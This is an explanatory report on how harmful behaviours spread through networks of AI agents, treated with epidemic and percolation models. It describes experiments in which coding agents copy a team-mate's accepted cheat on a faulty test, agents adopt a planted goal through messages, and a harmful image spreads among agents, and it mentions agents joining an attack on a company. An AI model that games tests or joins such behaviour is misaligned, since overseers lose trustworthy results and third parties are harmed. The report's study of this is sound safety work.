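# How harmful behaviours spread through networks of interacting AI agents

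## Agents, links and what it means for a behaviour to spread

Harmful behaviour spreads through a network of AI agents when one agent's conduct makes other agents more likely to act the same way, and those agents then have the same effect on others. The behaviour might be cheating on a test, holding a false belief or dropping an assigned task for some other goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says this is worth studying for a practical reason, because agents are taking on work in shared codebases and markets, and their interactions with one another could plausibly come to outnumber those involving people. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, start from the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, and ask how other agents come to join in an unsafe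 strategy that one agent found.

### Agents, and the two ways their behaviour changes

In this report, an agent is a running session of a language model that can read inputs, take actions (such as editing a file or running a command) and produce outputs that others may read. A company can run a thousand sessions of one model at once, and each counts as a separate agent because some can misbehave while the rest work normally.

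A session's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and every session of a model shares them. The context is the text one session works from: its instructions, its task, messages from others, files it has opened and its own earlier steps. Running a session normally doesn't change the weights, but every step adds to the context, and that can be enough to change behaviour drastically. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) put coding agents in teams whose members could read a record of one another's work. When the record held only honest code, 4% of agents broke the rule against cheating. When it held a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw the cheat broke the rule. The weights and the instruction forbidding cheating were the same in both cases.

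A change in an agent's context should disappear when the session ends, unless the agent has written something down. Vaid found that little survived through notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that behaviour did outlast a wiped context, because the agents had stored it in memory files. The difference may be that the ideas in their experiments encouraged agents to pass them on, while a programmer's notes on a finished problem do not.

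Training changes the model's weights, so every later session starts with the new behaviour, and clearing the context does not remove it.

### Three channels

An agent can pick up a behaviour by copying work it can see, even if no one persuades or addresses it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An agent that opened the team's record could find a team-mate's code that passed by cheating, and write its own version.

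Behaviours can also spread through messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues set six agents to work on a shared software project and gave one of them a devotion to whales and the goal of spreading it. That agent could only message the others. In one run, the others adopted its cause, started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files.

The third channel is training on another model's outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, from earlier work by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes comes to favour cats. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that this happens only when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand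 and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture, though it was usually far weaker than between copies of one model.

The channels differ in reach. Visible work affects the agents that open the file, a message affects the agents that receive it, and training affects every future session of the student model.

### Common cause, exposure, adoption and onward transmission

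When twenty agents make the same harmful mistake, it may have spread among them, or they may all have had the same flaw from the start. The second explanation, a common cause, has to be taken seriously because language models are so similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models, which had no contact with one another during the test, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so using several suppliers only partly solves the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping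 training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that respond alike to common information from errors that travel through a network.

Instructions can also be a common cause. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

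An agent is exposed to a behaviour when it reads, receives or trains on the output of an adopter, which is an agent that currently shows the behaviour. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which follows mentions of new capabilities through communities of agents, treats exposure as necessary for adoption and the rate of exposure as an upper limit on how fast a behaviour spreads. Exposure can be unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined the software that researchers use to test many agents in parallel, and found a default setup in which two supposedly separate runs could pass data to each other. Their probe showed that this path exists, but not that an agent ever used it.

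An agent adopts a behaviour when it sees the behaviour and then shows it, and the transmission probability is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption. Wu and colleagues gave agents half-finished unsafe work to continue in 20 scenarios. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. An agent that is unlikely to originate a behaviour can therefore still be very likely to adopt it. Exposure can also fail to lead to adoption. In all 84 of Vaid's cases, Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, but it reported the faulty test.

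Onward transmission requires a new adopter's own output to reach and convert another agent. Without it, a behaviour stops with its first readers, even if all of them adopt it. Even with onward transmission, chains fade quickly when each adopter reaches few new readers. If each adopter reaches one new reader, and each reader adopts with probability one half, the chance of four adoptions in a row is one in sixteen. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested onward transmission by letting the first agent message only one other agent, which could then reach the rest. Ideas that had done well when the first agent could message everyone usually failed at the second hop, though some got through. Wu and colleagues' handoff test stops after one hop, and they state that it does not identify onward transmission.

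### Networks and clustering

A network consists of agents and the links between them. A link runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output can reach the second. If B reads A's code but A never sees B's, behaviour can pass only from A to B. Training links mostly run one way, from teacher to student, while chat links usually run both ways. Much of the mathematical theory assumes two-way links, so it fits chat links better than training links.

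An agent's neighbours are the agents it shares a link with, and its degree, written k, is the number of neighbours it has. A hub is an agent with a far higher degree than most. In a well-mixed population, every agent can meet every other. A team whose members all read a single shared record is close to well-mixed. In a random regular network, every agent has the same degree, but the links are otherwise random. A lattice has a fixed, repeating pattern of links, like the squares of a grid. In a ring lattice, the agents form a circle and each is linked to the few agents nearest to it on either side.

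The clustering coefficient measures how far an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. An agent with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours. If T of those pairs share a link, the agent's coefficient is

C = 2T / (k(k − 1)),

and the coefficient of the network is the average over its agents.

In an example network of six agents, A to F, seven two-way links form two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by the link C–D. Replacing the links B–C and D–F with B–D and C–F turns the network into a ring (C, A, B, D, E, F and back to C) with the link C–D cutting across it. Every agent keeps the same degree.

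| Agent | Degree in both drawings | C in the two triangles | C in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average | 2.33 | 0.78 | 0 |

Suppose A adopts a behaviour and every exposure leads to adoption. After two steps, the behaviour has reached four agents in the triangles and five in the ring. Spread is slower in the triangles because B's links lead only to A and C, which have already adopted. This clustering helps the behaviour spread, however, if an agent adopts only when two of its neighbours have done so. If A and B start as adopters, C adopts in the triangles because it is linked to both, and the spread stops there. In the ring, no agent has two adopting neighbours, so the behaviour doesn't spread.

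Experiments on agents make this comparison at larger scale. Vaid compared two networks of 256 agents with six neighbours each, one a triangular lattice and the other with the links reshuffled. In the lattice, 6 of the 15 pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, a clustering coefficient of 0.40; random links among 256 agents should give roughly 0.02. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, compared a ring lattice with a coefficient of 0.60 to a nearly random network with 0.20. They used only 30 agents, and in a group that small two neighbours are often linked by chance. Theory usually assumes that random networks have almost no clustering, which is reasonable for 256 agents but not for 30.

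### Simple contagion, complex contagion and recovery

One of the two behaviours in the six-agent example is a simple contagion and the other is a complex contagion. In simple contagion, one adopting neighbour can be enough, and exposures act independently. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, an agent with m adopting neighbours adopts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.2, this gives 20%, 36% and 49% for one, two and three adopters, so each additional adopter raises the probability a little less than the one before. In complex contagion, an agent becomes likely to adopt only after exposure to several adopters. The response curve, which plots the probability of adoption against the number or share of adopting neighbours, therefore stays low at first and climbs steeply later.

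Agents can show either pattern, depending on the behaviour, the source and the agent's instructions. Banerjee and Moghaddas told agents how many of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve as that number rose. For a plausible claim, adoption reached 50% with three endorsing experts, or with an interpolated 9.4 peers described as unreliable. Yet when the same model was instructed to be credulous, it adopted claims that only one peer had accepted. In Vaid's coding task, one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

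An adopter recovers when it stops showing the behaviour. Wu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it corrects itself or if an operator resets or isolates it, and they assume that a recovered agent can adopt the behaviour again. If training has altered the model's weights, resetting the agent is not enough for recovery, and developers must retrain or replace the model.

### What theory, experiments and observation can show

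Theoretical work assumes a rule for how agents adopt a behaviour and derives from it what a population will do. Its conclusions are only as reliable as that rule, and the mathematics cannot show whether real agents follow it. Banerjee and Moghaddas partly addressed this problem by measuring the rule before letting agents act on it in a network, but they tested only two small models and two kinds of everyday claim.

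Experiments can establish causes because the researcher controls what each agent sees. When Vaid showed agents an identical cheat and changed only its label, any difference in copying beyond chance had to be caused by the label. But the setting was staged. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had one faulty test, so the results provide little evidence about how often such chains of copying begin in ordinary use.

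Observing deployed agents is more realistic than experimenting on them, but it rarely isolates a cause. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion as the effect of one person's earlier outcome on another's later one, and uses imaginary students to show why it is hard to detect. Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have stopped both of them running, and both then gain weight. Cam and Sam live in a neighbourhood where fast food replaces the grocery store and the gym, and both gain weight. In each pair, one friend's weight gain follows the other's, although neither friend influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that, in general, researchers can separate influence from the tendency of similar people to form ties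 only by making strong assumptions about the social process or about how completely they have measured people's traits.

AI agents are probably a harder case than students, because operators often connect agents that run the same model, under similar instructions, on similar work. This combines Pat and Lee's problem with Cam and Sam's. Data from linked agents is also partly redundant, so a log of a thousand agents can contain far less information than a thousand independent cases, and the usual margins of error are too narrow. When many agents turn up on one message board, they may have told one another about it, but Wu and colleagues note that they could also have had the same task inputs, found the board independently or read about it on the public web.

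## Mean-field models of spread by contact

A mean-field model tracks the share of agents that have adopted a behaviour and assumes that every agent meets adopters in proportion to that share, regardless of who its neighbours are. Epidemiologists developed such models for disease, and most formulas for spread among AI agents are based on theirs and likewise describe simple contagion.

### The basic equation

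Let p be the share of agents that are adopters. Suppose an adopter would convert b others per round, on average, if everyone it met were still a non-adopter. In a well-mixed population only a share 1 − p of the agents it meets are non-adopters, so it converts b(1 − p). Multiplying by the share of adopters gives b p(1 − p) new adopters per round. If adopters recover at rate g per round, and can adopt again later, the population loses g p of them. The share therefore changes at the rate

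dp/dt = b p(1 − p) − g p.

While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (b − g)p. The behaviour then grows exponentially if b is above g and fades if b is below g. As the behaviour spreads, more of the adopters' contacts are with agents that have already adopted it. Growth stops when b(1 − p) = g, so the final share is 1 − g/b.

With b = 0.6 and g = 0.1, the final share is 83%. Individual agents keep recovering and adopting again, but the total stays level. The full solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and it reaches half the final share after

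t = ln(p\*/p₀ − 1) / (b − g)

rounds, where p\* is the final share and p₀ the starting share. One adopter among 1,000 agents gets there in about 13 rounds, and one among a million in about 27. A population a thousand times larger costs only 14 more rounds, because exponential growth covers every factor of a thousand in the same time. The time to spread grows with the logarithm of population size.

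Faster recovery lowers the final share and delays the halfway point, so containment can slow the spread considerably even when it is too weak to stop it. Among 1,000 agents, raising g to 0.3 reduces the final share to 50% and moves the halfway point to round 21. At g = 0.5, the final share is 17% and the halfway point is round 51. At g = 0.6, the behaviour no longer spreads.

The equation describes averages. Even when b is greater than g, a behaviour may fail to take off, because a single first adopter may recover before it converts anyone. If conversions and recoveries happen at random with constant rates, a chain that starts from one agent in a large population dies out with probability g/b, which is one in six for the first set of numbers.

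### Agents paired at random

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied an equation of this kind to AI agents in *Agent Smith*. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that reads images as well as text, so the work is now mainly of historical interest. But it is still the clearest case of a mean-field model matching what simulated agents did.

In every round, the software split the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them off. Each questioner chose an image from its memory and sent it with a question to its partner, which stored the image. The researchers put a harmful image into the memory of one agent. An agent holding that image is a carrier, and a carrier may or may not produce the harmful output. Let c be the share of carriers, β the chance that a carrier passes the image to a non-carrier it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image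 in a given round. Then

dc/dt = β c(1 − c)/2 − γ c.

β is halved because N agents hold only N/2 chats per round, and the image moves in one direction in each. This is the basic equation with b = β/2 and g = γ. The image therefore spreads only if β is above 2γ, and the final share of carriers is then 1 − 2γ/β. If transmission never fails and carriers never recover, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

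The equation fit the observations well. With β = 1 and γ = 0, its round-by-round version gives 14% of 256 agents producing the harmful output in round 8 and 90% in round 16. Gu and colleagues observed 14% and 91% when the agents' conversations were short and similar, and 10–12% and 81–87% when the conversations were more varied. A close match should be expected here because the software re-paired the agents at random every round, as the equation assumes.

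The equation matches recovery less closely. Agents recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of memory, so a shorter memory should mean faster recovery. Cutting the memory from ten images to two slowed the spread, reducing the share of agents showing the behaviour in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%, but the share still passed 90% by about round 24. A constant recovery rate can't explain that. An agent received a new image every second round on average, so a two-image memory should have lost the harmful one after about four rounds. That gives a recovery rate γ of roughly 0.25 and a final share of 50%. The share probably rose higher because, once most agents were carriers, the new images arriving were further copies of the harmful one. Recovery probably became harder as the behaviour became more common, which the equation doesn't account for.

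The paper's best-known run, with a million agents, began with 1,024 carriers, although one figure caption gives the number as one. Nearly all agents had adopted the harmful behaviour before round 32. By the paper's formula, starting from a single carrier would have taken about 14 more rounds. In some failed runs, the image kept spreading but its carriers stopped producing the harmful output, so an equation that correctly predicts the number of carriers can still overstate how many agents misbehave.

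### Adding the links

Most agents do not meet a new random partner each round. They read the same few others repeatedly, and a model can include this by giving each link its own rate. Let τ be the rate at which an adopter converts one particular non-adopting neighbour. If every agent has k neighbours, b becomes τk, and the behaviour grows when

τ/g > 1/k.

With six neighbours each, a behaviour spreads if the rate per link is more than a sixth of the recovery rate.

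Hubs lower the threshold, because an agent with many links is both easier to reach and able to reach more agents once it adopts. Following a random link leads to an agent with probability proportional to its degree. The agent at the far end therefore has, on average, as many neighbours as the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, and this number takes the place of k. The condition becomes

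τ/g > (mean degree) / (mean squared degree).

Suppose 990 agents have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 204 each. The mean degree is 6, as before, but the mean squared degree is 432, so the threshold drops from 1/6 to 1/72. A behaviour too weak to spread in the equal network could spread easily in this one.

A third version uses the whole map of links. It gives each agent i its own probability of being an adopter, pᵢ, and writes the links as a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j's output reaches agent i and 0 otherwise:

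dpᵢ/dt = τ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ − g pᵢ.

While adopters are rare, each generation of spread amounts to multiplying the list of probabilities by A. In a connected network with two-way links, repeating this eventually stretches the list by a fixed factor per generation. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of A, written λ. The behaviour grows when

τ/g > 1/λ.

This is the spectral threshold. For five agents, λ is 4 if every agent reads every other agent, 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a central manager, and 1.73 for a line with two-way links. For a line with one-way links it is 0, because nothing an agent passes on can return to it.

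### Why clustering drops out

If every agent in a network has degree k, then λ = k. When every agent has the value 1, multiplying by A replaces each value with the sum of the neighbours' values, which is k, so k is an eigenvalue. No eigenvalue can be larger, because a sum over k neighbours is at most k times the largest value in the network.

That argument does not include clustering. Vaid's clustered lattice and its reshuffled counterpart both have λ = 6, so the models give them the same threshold and the same final share. The two networks in the six-agent example from the first section also match, although their agents do not all have equal degree. The two joined triangles and the ring both have λ = 2.41 and a degree-based threshold of 0.41, yet a simple contagion spread more slowly in the triangles.

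The spectral version does keep the map of links, so its early curves from a single starting adopter can differ between a lattice and a random network. However, it wrongly treats neighbours' states as independent. When one agent in the triangular lattice converts another, the new adopter has six neighbours. One is the agent that converted it, two are also neighbours of that agent and may have adopted already, and only the other three are agents that the first could not already reach. A mean-field model treats all six as potential converts. Pair approximation partly corrects this error by also tracking the states of linked pairs.

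### Fits to teams of language models

Several papers in 2026 fitted models of this kind to real language-model teams. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a round-by-round version of the spectral model to study how errors spread through collaborating agents. Agents adopt an error according to the simple contagion formula given earlier, where β is the chance that one exposure succeeds, and adopters recover with probability δ. The number of adopters should grow at first when βλ is greater than δ.

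They calibrated the model on five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each of four team structures. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter if its output contained the codeword. For each structure, they chose the values of β and δ that best matched the average share of adopters.

| Team structure | Largest eigenvalue λ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Modelled share of adopters at the end |
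|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way line | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Line with some links back | 0 to 1.73, depending on which links exist | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves miss the data by about 3 to 7 percentage points in a typical round, but this is weak evidence for the model because the fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points on a rising curve. β is supposed to describe how easily an agent picks something up, and the matrix already represents who reads whom, so β should be about the same in every structure. However, it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. It has evidently absorbed some of the effect of structure, so a value measured in one team would give poor predictions for another.

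The threshold does worse than the curves. In the one-way line λ is 0, so the criterion predicts that the codeword will fade, but the codeword reached about nine agents in ten. An eigenvalue describes growth that feeds back through loops over many generations. A line has no loops, and the codeword passed from one end to the other before any agent forgot it. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks claims before passing them on. In one team it cut the final share of adopters from 80% to 4% and the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04. The drop in β seems to reflect a real reduction in spread, but the threshold adds little. The fitted recovery rate δ was zero, so βλ was still above δ, and the criterion did not distinguish the team with the filter from the team without it. The paper describes the indicator as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

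A codeword also makes no claim that an agent could doubt, so near-zero recovery in this test is weak evidence of how agents recover from false beliefs. When the researchers fitted the same model to logs of runs with harmful planted content, its typical error grew to about 17 percentage points.

Their most informative result on structure came from changing where an error entered. In two teams built around a manager, an error planted with the manager reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 10% of agents in one team and 16% in the other. The model predicts a much smaller effect of starting at the hub. In a star of four agents, an error at the hub counts about 1.7 times as much toward early spread as an error at a worker, and the gap should shrink as the error spreads. The observed ratios were 10 and about 6. Workers probably accepted the manager's statements far more readily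 than the manager accepted theirs, and a model with one β for every link cannot represent that difference.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured influence between each pair of agents and computed the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Three copies of the model DeepSeek-chat judged one another's answers. Each kept a set of weights on five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step, and shifted weight towards whichever strategy the judge preferred. The influence coefficient for each pair is the distance the weights moved over 20 rounds, relative to their size. Averaged over random seeds, the six coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, though Liu gives the number of seeds as two in some places and four in others. The largest eigenvalue was 1.39, and Liu interprets a value above 1 as a cascade in a fully connected team.

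This evidence doesn't support a cascade. The matrix has a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so any influence between agents pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Liu concedes that the test is "nearly tautological". Without those entries, the eigenvalue is 0.39, and 0.30 for a mixed team of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. Both are below the ordinary threshold of 1, so influence would fade. A more basic problem is that the coefficient is a distance, so it counts random drift as influence. The average coefficient was 0.169 when coin flips replaced the judges and 0.149 with real judges in the mixed team, a difference well within chance (p = 0.589). The coin flips also produced an eigenvalue of about 1.19, which the test counts as a cascade. The only direct run of the fully connected team used a single seed, and its agents' strategy mixes became 1–2% less even.

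*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026), an audit by the same author, lists the network measure as failing its comparison with chance. It also shows how a simulator can produce a false effect. The audit's own measure compares how far agents' outputs depart from an even spread with and without communication, and a score of 1 means no effect. In simulation, agents working with images scored 1.40. Switching off a module that shifted only the image agents' outputs lowered the score to 0.87. With the module on, image agents that never communicated had scored about 1.5, so contact between agents was not the cause. On real models, text exchange among agents with the same persona gave a score of about 1.0. An earlier score of 3.3, from only five repetitions, turned out to be noise. The audit lists 5 of its 11 conditions as tested on real models.

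### Useful communication against spread

Cutting links reduces agents' exposure to errors, but also to information that could correct them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines both effects in one model. Each agent is in one of four states with respect to a single false claim: it has not received the claim, has received it without repeating it, asserts it, or has rejected it. Let q be the chance that an exposed agent goes on to assert the claim, and let T be the expected exposure that an asserting agent gives each neighbour before someone corrects it. The number of agents asserting the claim grows at first if qTλ is above 1. When every agent has degree k, qTλ equals qTk, so here too the threshold does not depend on clustering.

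For accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its k neighbours. If every answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The two requirements can then collide. With 32 agents and T = 0.12:

- At q = 1/6, no network of this size lets the claim grow, so accuracy alone decides the degree.
- At q = 1/3, any equal degree from 16 to 24 satisfies both requirements.
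- At q = 2/3, the claim grows at any degree above 12, so no network is both accurate enough and safe.

The accuracy half of the model is optimistic because language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. The sixteenth neighbour therefore adds less than an independent opinion would. Real teams would need more links to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all, and the safe range would be narrower.

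The calculation above assumes that each new link carries as much exposure as the old ones. If a sender instead divides a fixed amount of exposure among its recipients, doubling the recipients halves the effect on each, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. The first assumption fits a shared file, where every reader gets the full text, while the second fits an agent that can send only ten messages and has to divide them among its recipients.

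Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated cascades on networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had asserted the claim. At q = 1/3, increasing the degree from 16 to 30 raised the growth factor qTk from 0.64 to 1.20 and the outbreak rate from 5% to 20%. The rate rose with the growth factor, as predicted, but it did not change suddenly at the threshold of 1, and most runs stayed small even above it. When exposure was divided among recipients, the growth factor was the same at every degree, but at q = 2/3 the outbreak rate still varied between 16% and 28% across degrees.

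They then tested six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented true-or-false style tasks. One agent started with a wrong claim, and each agent had 2, 4 or 5 neighbours. The first agent converted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others respectively, which is one third of those exposed in each case. This is the most direct support for the idea that spread rises in proportion to the number of neighbours, but it is limited. The averages would be the same if all exposed agents adopted the claim in a third of the tasks and none did in the rest. Copies of one model could easily behave like that, and their adoptions would then not be independent.

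In a subset of 12 tasks, the researchers let the cascades continue. By the end, 20% of the other agents had adopted the claim at degree 2, and 33% had at degrees 4 and 5. At degree 5, the first agent had already exposed everyone, so its converts had no one new to reach, even though their average number, 1.67, would normally suggest growth.

### What a handful of agents can show

All of these fits suffer from the same shortage of agents. A threshold describes the early phase of spread in a large population, when adopters are rare and seldom meet. In a team of five, the first adopter is 20% of the population, and two doublings leave only one agent to convert, whereas a thousand agents allow nearly ten doublings. With only two doublings, it is hard to distinguish exponential growth from a message moving down a line, or a growth factor of 1.2 from one of 0.8. Five rounds are also too few to estimate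 slow recovery, which affects the long-run share of adopters.

Small teams are better suited to measuring a model's inputs, such as how often one exposure converts an agent, how much a filter lowers that rate, and whether a manager influences other agents more than a worker does. A real test of the model would measure those values in small teams and then use them, without refitting, to predict how the behaviour spreads through a larger network.

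Experiments on small teams could also test the models' assumption that clustering doesn't affect spread. None of these fits to language-model teams tested it. Six agents with three neighbours each are enough. In one arrangement, the agents form two triangles and each agent is also linked to its counterpart in the other triangle, which gives a clustering coefficient of 1/3. In the other, they form two groups of three and each agent is linked to every agent in the other group but to none in its own, which gives a coefficient of 0. Both arrangements have a spectral threshold of 1/3.

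## How clustering slows or stalls spread, and the pair-based models that show it

Clustering slows a simple contagion by leaving each new adopter with fewer agents to convert. On the triangular lattice, one of a new adopter's six neighbours is its source and two more are linked to that source, so only three are agents the source couldn't convert directly. In a random regular network of degree six, the number is almost always five, because two linked agents almost never share a neighbour. The difference in how many agents the behaviour can reach grows with each step.

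| Steps from the first adopter | Agents within reach on the triangular lattice | Agents within reach in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 19 | 37 |
| 3 | 37 | 187 |
| 4 | 61 | 937 |

The counts include the first adopter. They are upper limits because they assume that every exposure leads to adoption. The tree is a network of the same degree with no loops. A large random network looks like a tree around any one agent, but a small one does so for only a few steps. With 256 agents, the spread runs out of new agents before completing the fourth step.

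### Wasted exposures and long paths

*Individual-based perspectives on R0*, a paper on disease, gives two reasons why local networks produce fewer new cases. Infected individuals sit next to one another, so each has fewer uninfected neighbours, and several infected individuals share the uninfected neighbours that remain. Both effects appear in the second step on the lattice. The six agents that adopted in the first step have six links each. Of these 36 links, 18 lead back to the first adopter or to one another, and the other 18 lead outwards to only 12 agents, because six of those 12 have two adopting neighbours each.

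The lattice also has long paths. The number of agents within r steps is 1 + 3r(r + 1), which grows with the square of r rather than exponentially. Reaching a million agents from the centre takes about 577 steps on the lattice and nine on the tree.

Path length and clustering are separate properties of a network. Dangerfield, Ross and Keeling (2008), in *Integrating stochasticity and network structure into an epidemic model*, list the two as distinct influences on an epidemic, along with differences in how many contacts people have. A square grid has long paths but no triangles, so its clustering coefficient is zero. Small, tightly linked teams joined to one another at random have high clustering and short paths. Reshuffling the links of a triangular lattice removes the clustering and also shortens the paths. In Vaid's comparison, 26% of agents cheated in the clustered networks and 34% in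 the random ones, a difference the design had little power to detect. Even if the difference were certain, a comparison of this kind could not show whether the loss of clustering or the shorter paths mattered.

Whether clustering slows a behaviour or stops it depends on how long adopters keep transmitting it. If adopters never recover and their neighbours keep reading their output, every link eventually transmits the behaviour, and it reaches every connected agent that can adopt it, so clustering only delays it. The behaviour can stall only if adopters stop passing it on or some agents are immune.

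### One chance per link

Suppose that an adopter has a limited time to convert each neighbour, succeeds with probability s, and then never transmits again, as when an agent posts its work to its neighbours once and shuts down. Each link then either works or fails, and the outcome is the same if the failures are chosen at random before the spread begins. The behaviour reaches exactly those agents that still have a path to the first adopter after the failed links are removed. Miller (2009) uses this equivalence, known as bond percolation, in *Percolation in clustered networks*.

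When s is low, the surviving links join agents into small islands. Above a threshold, one island contains a sizeable share of the network, however large the network is. In a random regular network, a new adopter has k − 1 neighbours besides its source and converts s(k − 1) of them on average, so the threshold is

s = 1/(k − 1),

which is 0.20 for six neighbours. On the triangular lattice, the threshold has an exact value of 2 sin(π/18), or about 0.35.

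A behaviour with s = 0.3 falls between these values. In a large random network, each early adopter converts 1.5 others on average. The behaviour takes off from a single adopter about 75% of the time and then reaches about 75% of agents. Miller notes that these two percentages are equal whenever links work independently. On the lattice, the same behaviour always dies out after reaching a limited patch of agents, even in a population of a billion. But in a lattice of 256 agents, that patch can be a large part of the population, so an experiment of that size may show no clear threshold.

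The value of s is the probability that an adopter converts a given neighbour, across all readings of its output. If the neighbour reads that output every round and each reading converts the neighbour with probability 0.1, then s is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n rounds. If the output stays visible for two rounds, s is 0.19 and the behaviour stalls in both networks. At three rounds, s is 0.27 and the behaviour spreads only in the random network. At five rounds, s is 0.41 and it spreads in both. Removing an adopter's output from view sooner can therefore limit spread as much as making agents harder to convert.

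These figures assume two-way links. If each agent's output instead has six readers chosen at random, and agents seldom read their own readers, the agent that passed on the behaviour is usually not among the adopter's six readers. All six can then be new adopters, and the threshold drops to 1/6.

### Separating clustering from path length

Theorists isolate the effect of clustering by building networks from tightly linked groups and joining the groups at random. The random links between groups keep paths short, and the size of the groups determines the clustering coefficient.

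Miller's version uses triangles. If every agent belongs to three triangles and has no other links, it has six neighbours and a clustering coefficient of 0.2. An adopter can convert another member of a triangle directly, with probability s, or, if that fails, through the third member, with probability s². The chance for each member is thus s + s² − s³. An agent that adopted through one of its triangles has two others, with four members in all, so the threshold is where

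4(s + s² − s³) = 1,

or s = 0.21. Without triangles it was 0.20. The detour through the third agent partly makes up for the exposures wasted inside the triangle.

Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett (2009), in *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks*, allowed larger groups, which permit much higher clustering. They compared three ways of building clustered networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, using networks with three, four and six neighbours per agent. Clustering raised the threshold in all of them.

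| Network | Clustering coefficient | Paths | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 0 | Short | 0.20 |
| Three triangles per agent, joined at random | 0.20 | Short | 0.21 |
| Two groups of four per agent, joined at random | 0.40 | Short | 0.24 |
| One group of six per agent, plus one outside link | 0.67 | Short | 0.31 |
| Triangular lattice | 0.40 | Long | 0.35 |

The network built from groups of four has the same degree and clustering coefficient as the lattice, but its threshold is much closer to the random network's. Without the lattice's local geometry, it has only about a quarter of the lattice's extra resistance over the random network. Even the groups of six, which are far more clustered, resist less than the lattice. At s = 0.3, a behaviour could spread widely through the overlapping groups of four but would stall on the lattice. An organisation that arranges its agents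 in tight teams, with random contacts between teams, should therefore not expect as much protection as a lattice would give.

Some studies report the opposite effect. *Properties of highly clustered networks* reports that the threshold fell as clustering rose, and attributes this to the redundant paths that clustering creates. Gleeson and colleagues attribute the result to comparing networks with the same average degree but different degree distributions, since hubs lower the threshold with or without triangles. The clustered networks had higher thresholds than unclustered networks with matching degrees.

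Matching degrees isn't quite enough either, because it also matters who links to whom. Miller constructed networks in which a third of the agents have two links, a third have four and a third have six. In one of them, the agents with six links belong to no triangles but link disproportionately to one another. Those links, rather than any triangles, make the threshold lower than in a purely random network with the same degrees. When Miller compared clustered networks with triangle-free ones that had the same mixing of degrees, clustering raised the threshold and reduced the number of agents reached.

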